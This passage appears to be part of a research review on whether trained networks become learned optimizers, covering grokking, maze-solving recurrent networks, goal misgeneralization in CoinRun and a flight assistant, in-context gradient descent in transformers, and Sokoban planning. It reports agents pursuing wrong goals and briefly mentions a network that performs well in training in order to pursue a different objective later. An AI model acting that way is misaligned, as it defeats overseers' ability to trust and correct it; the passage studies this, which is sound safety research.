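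The sum $120 + 5$ leaves a remainder of 12 after division by 113, but the network can't compute this because its table of number weights has no row for 120. A new row with random weights would put 120 at an arbitrary point instead of at the position of 7, where it belongs on every circle. If an engineer copied the row for 7 into the new row, the existing circuit would handle 120 correctly. The rule for adding angles therefore covers more cases than the network can use, because the network can only turn symbols in its table into angles.

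In the cases that researchers understand best, a neural network can succeed on new kinds of input by applying a fixed rule, without a more flexible process such as searching for an answer that fits.

### New facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from them. One task was composition, which joins two facts. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The data described 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The network trained on all 40,000 facts, but on no conclusions drawn from 5 percent of them. It trained on some of the conclusions drawn from the other 95 percent, and the researchers held back the rest.

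The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had never scored above 9.2 percent on the held-back conclusions. It was nearly perfect on them after about 50 times as many steps, which is another case of grokking. Its accuracy on conclusions from the 5 percent was still zero after 2 million steps.

A second task gave a different result. Each of 1,000 entities had a value for attributes such as age, and the network had to work out which of two entities was younger. The researchers left 10 percent of these facts out of all training comparisons, but after long training, the network also compared entities correctly using those facts.

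To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced single activations with activations from a slightly different input and checked whether the prediction changed. In the composition task, the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. The network therefore needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers, and training creates that copy only if the fact serves as the second step in reaching some conclusion in the training data. The 5 percent of facts never served as a second step. When the network failed on them, its middle layer still contained the correct intermediate entity, so only the second look-up had failed. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both facts at once and the upper layers compare the two values. The network stores a new fact in the same place as the others, so it can use the new fact immediately.

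The researchers tested this explanation by making the last four layers share their weights with the first four. Composition then began to work on the new facts, though much later than on the familiar ones. Sharing weights only gives the second look-up access to the same facts as the first, and doesn't let the network consider alternatives. So a fixed sequence of look-ups explains both the failure and the success.

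Wang and colleagues also built a task that seems to require search. They removed the ages of some entities from the training data and included only a few comparisons between those entities and others. To compare two entities of unknown age, one has to find a chain through two others. For example, if A is younger than C, C is younger than D, and D is younger than B, then A is younger than B. Each unknown entity appeared in more than 50 facts on average, and each useful intermediate in more than 900. The network was right 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

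The network ran the same circuit as before. During training, it had already inferred most of the missing ages, although nobody had trained it to output them. To answer a question, it only had to look up two ages and compare them, so it didn't need to search.

### Larger mazes

Recurrent networks can extend what they learned by running for longer. They apply the same layers again and again:

$$u_j = T(u_{j-1}, d)$$

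Here $d$ is the input, $u_j$ is the network's internal state after $j$ rounds, and $T$ is the repeated part of the network. Since the weights don't depend on the number of rounds, an experimenter can run more rounds on a harder problem.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran et al., 2024) examines such a network, DT-Net, which other researchers trained on pictures of 9 × 9 mazes to return a picture of the path from start to finish. When run for 3,000 rounds, it solved all the test mazes, including 100 that measured 99 × 99.

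A simple procedure called dead-end filling could produce this result. It fills in any open square, other than the start or finish, that has only one open neighbor, because no path can pass through such a square. This may create a new dead end next to it, which the procedure fills next. If the maze has no loops, only the path from start to finish remains. A larger maze takes more rounds, but the rule for each square stays the same, and the procedure never generates or evaluates candidate routes.

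Dead-end filling fails in mazes with loops because a loop contains no dead ends, so the procedure leaves all of it in the picture. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net and dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes, with and without loops, and the outputs agreed on 98.8 percent of them. On mazes with loops, DT-Net gave the same wrong answers, with whole loops left in, and running it for more than 30 rounds did not help.

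Loops help show whether a network is searching, because a maze without them has only one route. A network searching for the shortest path would have to choose one way around a loop, but DT-Net kept both.

DT-Net does not match dead-end filling perfectly, though. In the training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbor. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent, although dead-end filling would have solved them. The network seems to have learned an approximation that depends on the start having only one open neighbor.

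Its internal state also rarely settled on a final value. On 98 of 100 59 × 59 mazes, the network ended up alternating between two states. A second network, PI-Net, always settled on a single state but made more mistakes on the largest mazes. These results count against convergence as a general explanation of how such networks extrapolate. Earlier researchers had suggested that explanation, which would make the networks more like gradient descent.

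When Knutson and colleagues added loops to the training mazes by giving each wall a 1 percent chance of opening, accuracy across all the test mazes jumped, but the retrained networks did worse at extending to larger sizes. The researchers could not match the retrained networks' outputs to any known algorithm, so a fixed procedure is only one possible explanation for how these networks work. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban also copes with larger boards than it trained on, and the evidence that it plans is much stronger than for the maze networks.

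### Longer sequences

Transformers often have difficulty extending a rule to longer inputs. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) lists failures in deduction, general algorithmic problems and adding longer numbers, though even a few long training examples can help considerably.

Repeating the same layers helps here too. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares two transformers trained on sequences of swaps. One ran a single block of layers once per swap, and the other had seven separate layers. Both were perfect on held-out sequences of the lengths they had trained on.

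| Number of swaps | Repeated block | Seven separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 11–19 | 90.6% | 28.1% |
| 20–40 | 4.6% | 0.0% |

Beyond 40 swaps, the repeated block had no advantage. A perfectly learned step would work at any length, so the network had learned something less exact. Small independent errors can't explain the drop. If every swap carried the same risk of error, doubling the length would square the accuracy, and $0.906^2$ is still about 82 percent. The step apparently works less well as the sequence grows. This looks like a fixed procedure that is reliable only near its training conditions.

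Theoretical work supports this. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves that certain simplified transformers generalize to longer sequences if their internal behavior on short training sequences can "simulate" their behavior on long ones. This requires sufficiently long training sequences, and more complex tasks need richer data. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) adds that, below some length, the examples are consistent with more than one rule, and these rules give different results on longer sequences. Neither result requires the network to search.

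Long training and weight decay, which helped networks find the general rule for modular addition, may be harmful here. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) describes transformers whose performance on texts longer than those in training peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and the best score on a long-text benchmark was 55 percent higher, but the score then fell by almost half by the end of training. The researchers hypothesize that the models fit the training length too closely. A network can therefore get better at the cases it trains on while generalizing less well to others.

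### A lander that heads for red ground

In all these examples, the networks responded to unfamiliar inputs with either right answers or plain errors. A network can also skillfully apply the wrong rule to an unfamiliar input. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with a red-door maze and an agent that might be an optimizer. Matthew Barnett later used a thought experiment about a simulated lunar lander to argue that the same failure can occur without internal search.

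The lander earns a reward for touching down on a landing pad. Two flags mark the pad, but during training the pad also happens to be red. The finished agent might run a program like this:

```
repeat:
    if red ground is to the left:
        left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
    if red ground is to the right:
        left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
    if red ground is directly below:
        both thrusters 35%
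```

Programmers call such a list of cases a switch statement, and it contains no candidate plans or scores. If the real pad is blue and a red crater is nearby, the program guides the lander smoothly into the crater. Barnett notes that one could say the lander is mistaken about where the pad is or that it has the wrong goal. Both are only an observer's descriptions, since the program finds the red ground correctly.

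Hubinger replied that this is still optimization, with the switch statement determining the objective. He thought it was natural for objectives to change from case to case, and that researchers could easily interpret them by reading the conditions. He worried more about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the optimization itself. He also accepted that simple agents can fail as the lander does. But he thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimization, though he was quite uncertain about this.

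Barnett answered the first point with another example, in which someone follows the instruction to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. An observer could describe this person as maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but the instruction is a simpler description. The choice of description matters in practice because a tool that looks inside a network for an objective and a search process could miss an agent made of rules.

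Barnett has the better case on this point. The lander does not meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer, and its piecewise objective only restates its rules, as does the trivial utility function that fits any network.

The second point is harder to settle. Barnett suggested that a switch statement could call on very capable subroutines, including one that computes the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that finding the route is itself a search. Barnett agreed, but argued that the fault would lie in the outer rules, which would still set the wrong destination, and not in the search. His example shows that the misaligned part of a system need not be the part that searches, but it doesn't show that an agent with no search anywhere could be as capable. The maze results give some reason to doubt that it could, since DT-Net's procedure worked on mazes over a hundred times larger in area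 than those in its training data but failed once there were two routes to choose between.

### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers soon produced failures like the lander's in trained networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

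In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

The CoinRun agents also contained what could be mistaken for an internal objective. The training method uses two outputs, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the actor were choosing moves to reach the positions the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. An investigator who took the critic's values for the agent's goal would have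 predicted the wrong behavior.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behavior there fits an agent description better than a device description. This is a test of behavior, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimizers.

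*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also defines the failure without reference to internal search. The system must still have the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behavior in the new setting fits some other goal, which the system doesn't have to represent internally. In one example, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it even though it received its negative rewards as input, and it scored far below a random policy.

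Another example did not use reinforcement learning. Researchers showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten conversations in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as $6+2$, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. A rule such as "ask a question first, then calculate" would explain this.

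Shah and colleagues also describe a flight-booking assistant that does search. It scores every available flight and picks the highest, using weights inferred from the past choices of a customer, Alice. Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, so her true weights are $-1$, $-5$ and $-3$. The assistant inferred $1$, $-5$ and $2$. The first three flights below are from their training example, and the last two illustrate a later choice.

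| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, nonstop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| | | |
| Cost 3, nonstop, day | **−3** | 3 |
| Cost 9, nonstop, night | −12 | **11** |

Both sets of weights lead to the same choice of flight in training, because Alice's dislike of stops determines the choice. When all the flights are nonstop, the assistant picks an expensive night flight. This is the same kind of failure as the lander's, but the assistant scores candidates against an objective that someone could replace by changing three numbers. We therefore can't tell whether a system searches just by observing goal misgeneralization.

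### Consistent choices and switchable policies

Later experiments make the behavioral evidence look even more like the work of an internal objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, some with one target and others with two targets in turn. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, most of which were unlike anything in its training. To summarize the choices, they gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the choice between objects $A$ and $B$ as

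$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency. The agents tended to go for objects that shared a feature with a training target. Shape usually mattered more than color, and features of the first target still influenced the agents after they trained on the second.

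These scores are part of Brown and Young's own model, and the researchers did not look for them inside the networks. A network could produce the same ranking just by steering toward whatever most strongly activates its detectors for certain shapes and colors. It would compare at most two signals, without evaluating any routes or outcomes.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built something close to Barnett's switch statement into a language model. They trained a small model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labeled A. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on those questions but fell from 40 percent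 to zero on identical questions labeled B.

Their explanation treats the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $w_i$ the weight of policy $i$. Rewarding answers to A increases Alice's weight and leaves both policies mostly unchanged. The model can still answer the questions labeled B, but it now almost always responds as Alice, who refuses them. Barzdukas and colleagues designed this behavior and don't expect natural failures to resemble it closely, but it shows that reward can select a rule with very different effects on other inputs without creating a search or an objective.

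Similar confusions occur in models that were not designed to fail. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that irrelevant cues, including keys that served no purpose, affected the agent. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association would be enough to cause this behavior, although a planner with a slightly wrong objective might behave the same way.

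### If a network does not search

A network that does no internal search cannot discover a new way to reach a wrong target by comparing plans. This reduces risk, because a planner can exploit options that training never favored. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a world model and a biased estimate of reward. A better world model would make the agent fail less often through incompetence, but could also make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

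A network without search can still have a milder form of this problem. A lander that got better at recognizing red ground would reach the crater more reliably. It would do so only in situations where its rules still work, but these can include many its designers never tested, as the 99 × 99 mazes show.

The remedies for the two kinds of network are also more alike than the mechanisms. Moving the coin in some training levels separates "go right" from "get the coin" whether the agent plans or reacts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to find such levels automatically, by training on those where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. In grid-world tests, agents trained this way were less prone to goal misgeneralization than agents trained on randomly varied levels. The method chooses levels based on the agent's performance, so it can work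 without anyone knowing whether the agent searches.

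## Solving a fixed regression problem inside a transformer

The best-documented candidates for learned optimizers are small transformers that fit a formula to examples in their input. Their layers appear to improve a poor initial fit step by step, as gradient descent does.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → 6, 4 →", it may continue with 8, even if that list wasn't in its training data. The weights don't change, so whatever the model learns from the examples exists only in its activations.

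Much of the research on how this works uses linear regression, which means finding weights $W$ that bring $Wx$ as close as possible to $y$ across the examples. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), researchers chose linear regression because statisticians already know the natural answers to such problems, so researchers can ask which known algorithm a trained transformer follows.

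### One attention layer, one gradient step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. The loss is the squared error on the $N$ examples in the prompt:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Wx_i - y_i\|^2$$

One step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

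$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

The layer never writes down a new $W$. It changes the data instead, which has the same effect because

$$(W + \Delta W)x_i - y_i = Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

The new weights make the same error on the original answer as the old weights make on an adjusted answer, so the layer only has to subtract $\Delta W x_i$ from each answer.

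Attention is well suited to this. Each position in the input holds one pair $(x_i, y_i)$. To update position $j$, the layer scores how well $x_j$ matches each $x_i$, multiplies each score by a value computed from position $i$, and adds up the results. In the construction, that value is the current prediction error, so the layer adds

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,(x_i^{\top}x_j) = -\Delta W x_j$$

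This requires linear attention, which uses the match scores unchanged. Standard transformers first apply softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

Take the examples $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$ and $(3,6)$ and ask for the answer at $x=4$. The initial weight is zero and the step size is 0.1. The match scores with 4 are 4, 8 and 12, so after one layer the prediction is

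$$\frac{0.1}{3}(4\cdot 2 + 8\cdot 4 + 12\cdot 6) \approx 3.73$$

Ordinary gradient descent would change the weight from 0 to 0.933, and $0.933 \times 4$ is also 3.73. Further layers repeat the step on the adjusted answers:

| Layers | Adjusted answers | Prediction for $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.07, 2.13, 3.20 | 3.73 |
| 2 | 0.57, 1.14, 1.71 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.61, 0.91 | 6.79 |

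The adjusted answers are the parts that the current fit does not yet explain. As they shrink toward zero, the prediction approaches 8.

### What training finds

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression tasks, each with ten examples. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. When they corrected for scale and averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, the resulting layer performed just as well. Averaging two networks that use different methods would normally produce a worse one. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together.

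Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Their predictions matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every layer so that the next step makes more progress. But simple averaging of the weights no longer worked for a network with five separate layers, so the evidence that this network uses GD++ is less direct.

The 2022 paper already uses the term "mesa-optimizers" for these networks, but their training consisted entirely of regression tasks. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, made a more detailed case with transformers that they trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. In the simplest version, each item $s_t$ is a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a hidden matrix gives the next item, apart from some noise. Every sequence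 had a new random matrix, so the network could not memorize one and had to infer it from the items so far. The researchers proposed that the network does this by fitting a matrix $\Phi$ of its own to reduce

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

A network can reduce this error only if it treats neighboring items as pairs of inputs and answers. The first layer seems to form these pairs, since probes could recover the previous item almost perfectly from its output at the current position. When given ready-made pairs, a network with one linear attention layer learned a computation almost identical to one step of gradient descent.

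In deeper linear networks, 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention head with almost no loss of performance. The researchers found the resulting formula hard to interpret, so they used probes again. With each layer, the probes became better at predicting both the next item and the rescaled inputs that the proposed algorithm requires. In standard transformers with three and seven attention layers, the error fell with sequence length in almost the same way as for three and seven steps of that algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to predict well rather than to imitate the transformers.

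The evidence is strongest for the one-layer transformer because it comes from comparing the weights themselves, while the evidence for deeper networks comes mostly from probes and error curves. Von Oswald and colleagues call their system a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say that mesa-optimization needs more study outside such controlled settings.

### MesaNet, where engineers supply the solver

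The 2023 paper also introduced a "mesa-layer" that computes the best fit outright instead of approaching it over many layers. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, developed it into a component for language models. At each position $t$, the layer finds the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{i \le t}\zeta_i\,\|\Phi k_i - v_i\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^{\top})\Big)$$

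The keys $k$ and values $v$, which the layer computes from the text so far, serve as inputs and answers. The factor $\zeta$ reduces the influence of older items, and $\Lambda$ penalizes large entries in $\Phi$. For a query $q_t$, the layer's output is

$$G_t(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1}q_t$$

where $G_t$ is the weighted sum of the products $v k^{\top}$ and $H_t$ is the weighted sum of the products $k k^{\top}$. For the three examples above, with no forgetting and no penalty, $G=28$ and $H=14$, so the output for a query of 4 is $28/14 \times 4 = 8$.

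In higher dimensions this means solving a system of linear equations. MesaNet uses the conjugate gradient method, which chooses each new direction so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress. For the equations $2x+y=5$ and $x+3y=10$, plain descent was still slightly off after three steps. Conjugate gradient starts at $(0,0)$, moves to about $(1.39, 2.78)$, and reaches the exact solution, $(1,3)$, on its second step. MesaNet can stop once the remaining error is small enough, so harder inputs get more steps.

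MesaNet performs optimization when it runs, but its designers specified the squared-error objective, the solver and the stopping rule. Training determines only what the solver works on, such as the keys, the values and the rate of forgetting. Like TreeQN, whose designers built in its tree search, MesaNet is therefore not evidence that training alone produces optimizers.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with up to one billion parameters. The MesaNets predicted text better than comparable recurrent models, but ordinary transformers were still better at recalling details from the context. Solving regression problems therefore seems useful for modeling language. This makes it more plausible that a transformer would learn to do something similar, but it does not show that any transformer has done so.

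### A faster method than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that gradient descent is the wrong description of what standard transformers learn. The best-fitting weights have an exact formula, $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the answers. The hard part is the inverse. With $S = X^{\top}X$, Newton's iteration finds it by repeatedly improving a guess $M$:

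$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_kSM_k$$

In the example with three pairs, $S=14$, so the guess should approach $1/14$. A starting guess of 0.02 has a relative error of 0.72. Each iteration squares this error, reducing it to 0.52, 0.27, 0.07 and then 0.005. Each gradient step in the table above multiplies the remaining error by about 0.53.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 20 unknown weights and up to 40 examples. They fitted a new output step to each layer to see what the network could predict at that point. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some matched hundreds of gradient descent steps. In a harder test, the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, but the transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. Another fast method, BFGS, also fit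 the results, so Fu and colleagues do not claim that the transformer runs exactly Newton's method.

More recent evidence suggests that the two sides may partly be describing the same computation. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices. They simplified the trained weights until a short update rule remained, and this rule closely reproduced the activations at every layer. It was the same rule as GD++, but they proved that it converges at the faster, second-order rate. They object to calling it gradient descent because the network transforms data directly and its training never refers to a parameter $W$ to optimize.

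Whether we describe the network as running gradient descent or Newton's iteration affects whether it counts as an optimizer. In gradient descent, the errors that the current $W$ makes on the examples determine the next change, so the network evaluates a candidate solution and uses the result. Newton's iteration also corrects a guess, but the guess is a matrix inverse that depends only on the inputs, and the answers $y$ are used only in a multiplication at the end. A network that worked this way would be closer to Gaussian elimination than to gradient descent.

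A single gradient step is even more ambiguous. If $W$ starts at zero, the layer's prediction after one step is a sum of the known answers, weighted by how similar each input is to the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and it need not involve optimization. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022 but argued that kernel smoothing does not explain how deeper networks improve their predictions over several layers.

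The equivalence also works in the other direction. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, start from the fact that any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as linear attention over all its training examples:

$$W_Tq = W_0q + \sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t\,(x_t^{\top}q)$$

Here $v_t$ is the error signal from training step $t$, scaled by the step size. The layer on the left is a fixed matrix that stores no examples, while the attention on the right looks up every example. Because both fit the same formula, we can't use the formula alone to tell which process a system carries out.

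Similar accuracy can be misleading too. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites 2024 research on inputs designed to cause errors. Inputs that caused errors in one transformer often did not do so in classical regression algorithms, or even in transformers trained from other random starting points.

### From small transformers to language models

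Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer weights can implement gradient descent from the claim that ordinary language models do so. Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from networks trained on the same kind of problem that later appears in the prompt. Ordinary language models train on text that rarely takes the form of such problems.

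Shen and colleagues also compared the 2022 construction with the language model LLaMA-7B. In a model of this size, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in two of the construction's matrices would be zero, but LLaMA's matrices have a much lower share of near-zero entries. This is evidence against LLaMA containing an exact copy of the construction, but not against gradient descent in general, because many different matrices can produce the same attention scores.

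Their argument from the order of examples is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, while reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer. Gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order, so this result excludes only the batch version. Shen and colleagues also found that examples in the prompt changed the output probabilities differently from gradient descent on the model's weights. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

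Some researchers still view transformers as optimizers. *When Context Sticks* (2026) treats the transformer as a "learned inner-loop optimizer" to study what happens when the examples in a prompt change partway through. It also describes two alternatives, in which a model might use the prompt to infer which of many familiar tasks it faces, or might rely on induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier match and copy what came next.

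In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued against simple matching for their number sequences because its errors grow quickly as the items get longer, while the errors of a least-squares fit hardly change. This argument may not apply to language, because words and sentences have a different structure.

### Where an objective can reside

If the small transformers do run gradient descent, they have options (the possible values of $W$), a standard for comparing them, and feedback from one layer to the next, but the standard is fixed.

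Suppose a prompt contains three examples, all with the input 1, whose answers are 1, 1 and 10. The weight that minimizes squared error is the average of the answers, 4, while the weight that minimizes absolute error is their median, 1. Someone who suspects that the 10 is a typo would prefer the median, but has no way to ask for it. New examples change the problem, but the network still minimizes squared error.

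Retargeting this network, for example from squared error to absolute error, would be difficult even for someone who could edit its weights. The gradient of the squared error uses the prediction error itself, which linear attention can compute as a weighted sum. The gradient of the absolute error uses only the error's sign, which a weighted sum cannot produce.

An objective can reside in a system's architecture, its weights or its input:

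| Location | Example | What a new input can change | How to replace the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | MesaNet's solver | The data to fit | Rewrite the layer |
| Weights | The trained regression transformer | The data to fit | Retrain the network or edit its weights |
| Input | A route planner that receives a destination | The map and the destination | Supply another destination |

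A system can combine designed and learned parts. Engineers chose the form of MesaNet's penalty on large matrices, but training sets its strength. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that transformers trained on examples with unknown amounts of noise learned to adjust their step sizes to the noise. The input can therefore influence how strongly a network responds to the examples, but it cannot replace the squared error.

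In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network that reads its target from the input. The network steers a mouse through pictures of mazes, and during training the cheese was always near the top right corner. The researchers found eleven channels, or grids of activations, that track the cheese's location. By changing these activations, they could partly control where the mouse went without retraining the network or moving the cheese. Their control was incomplete because the network represents its target redundantly and also pursues other goals, depending on the maze.

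These edits show that the network's target can be partly replaced, but they don't show that the network compares routes. Heuristics that steer toward whatever location the channels mark could respond in the same way. There is better evidence that the regression transformer optimizes, but its target can't be replaced at run time.

### Whether a fixed-objective optimizer is dangerous

The regression transformer has an internal objective that differs from its training objective, which is the mismatch that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Training improves its predictions of the missing answer, while the internal process reduces the error on the examples in its input.

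An experiment in the 2023 paper shows how an internal objective can be wrong for a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained transformers ordinary regression problems, with inputs and answers listed in turn. The transformers had learned to predict every item from the one before it, so they also predicted each new input from the previous answer. For example, the list 1, 3, −2, −6 contains two examples of multiplying by 3, but a least-squares fit to all neighboring pairs includes the meaningless step from 3 to −2 and gives a multiplier of about 0.64 instead of 3.

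The transformers still improved with more examples, but less than they could have. Ordinary least squares on the same neighboring pairs had a similar error curve, which supports this explanation. Training a special separator and placing it between the examples improved predictions considerably.

As in the maze with red objects, a method that still works is serving the wrong objective, but here the harm is limited to poor predictions. The solver chooses only among regression weights, and its objective depends only on numbers already in the prompt. A better solver would fit those numbers more closely, but influencing users or avoiding retraining would not improve the fit. The most serious scenario in the 2019 paper is a network that performs well in training so that it can pursue a different objective later, which requires an objective that extends beyond the current input. The researchers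 who studied planning in a network that plays Sokoban likewise do not consider in-context gradient descent agentic.

A fixed objective does not by itself make an optimizer safe. A system that ranked real-world plans by a faulty objective stored in its weights could do great harm, and correcting it would be harder than giving a route planner a new destination. The regression transformer is less worrying because it evaluates how well a function fits data, not which plan to carry out. If an agent used such a solver to predict the results of its actions, the risk would depend on how the rest of the agent chose among those actions.

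## Planning learned by a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may become unsolvable. Solving a level usually requires planning routes for the boxes before pushing any of them. A network that learned to do this would be closer to the kind of learned optimizer that worried Hubinger and colleagues than the regression transformers are, because it would choose among courses of action.

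### A network without a built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on 900,000 Sokoban levels. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 board whose outer squares are walls.

The best-studied version has three layers. Each layer's memory consists of 32 channels, which are grids of numbers with the same layout as the board. To update a square, a layer takes weighted sums over that square and its eight neighbors. It uses the same small tables of weights, called kernels, at every square. The three layers run three times before each move, and their memory carries over to the next move.

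DRC is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting how a move will change the board. They also gave it no search procedure, and it learned from rewards. The copy that later researchers analyzed earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps without pushing a box off a target earned $4 + 10 - 3 = 11$ points.

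DRC's design still helps with Sokoban, because a memory shaped like the board suits a game about moving things one square at a time. When Guez and colleagues replaced its grids with a memory that had no spatial layout, the network solved 74 percent of the test levels, compared with 99 percent for DRC.

### Early signs of planning

DRC did better than networks with planning built into their design, such as ATreeC, a close relative of TreeQN, which solved 57 percent of the same levels. DRC also worked on harder puzzles than those it had trained on. Its performance fell by only 3.5 percent when Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven.

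To test whether the network could use extra time, they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it processed the same board repeatedly before acting. It then solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the network without a spatial memory did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues later trained their own copy of the network for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), and six extra steps raised the share of levels it solved from 76.6 to 81.3 percent.

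Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behavior. They asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should not count as a planner because of its internal workings. Those workings do matter for deciding whether a network is a learned optimizer, because a procedure that never compares routes can also benefit from extra time, as the maze network DT-Net showed.

### Reading the plan with probes

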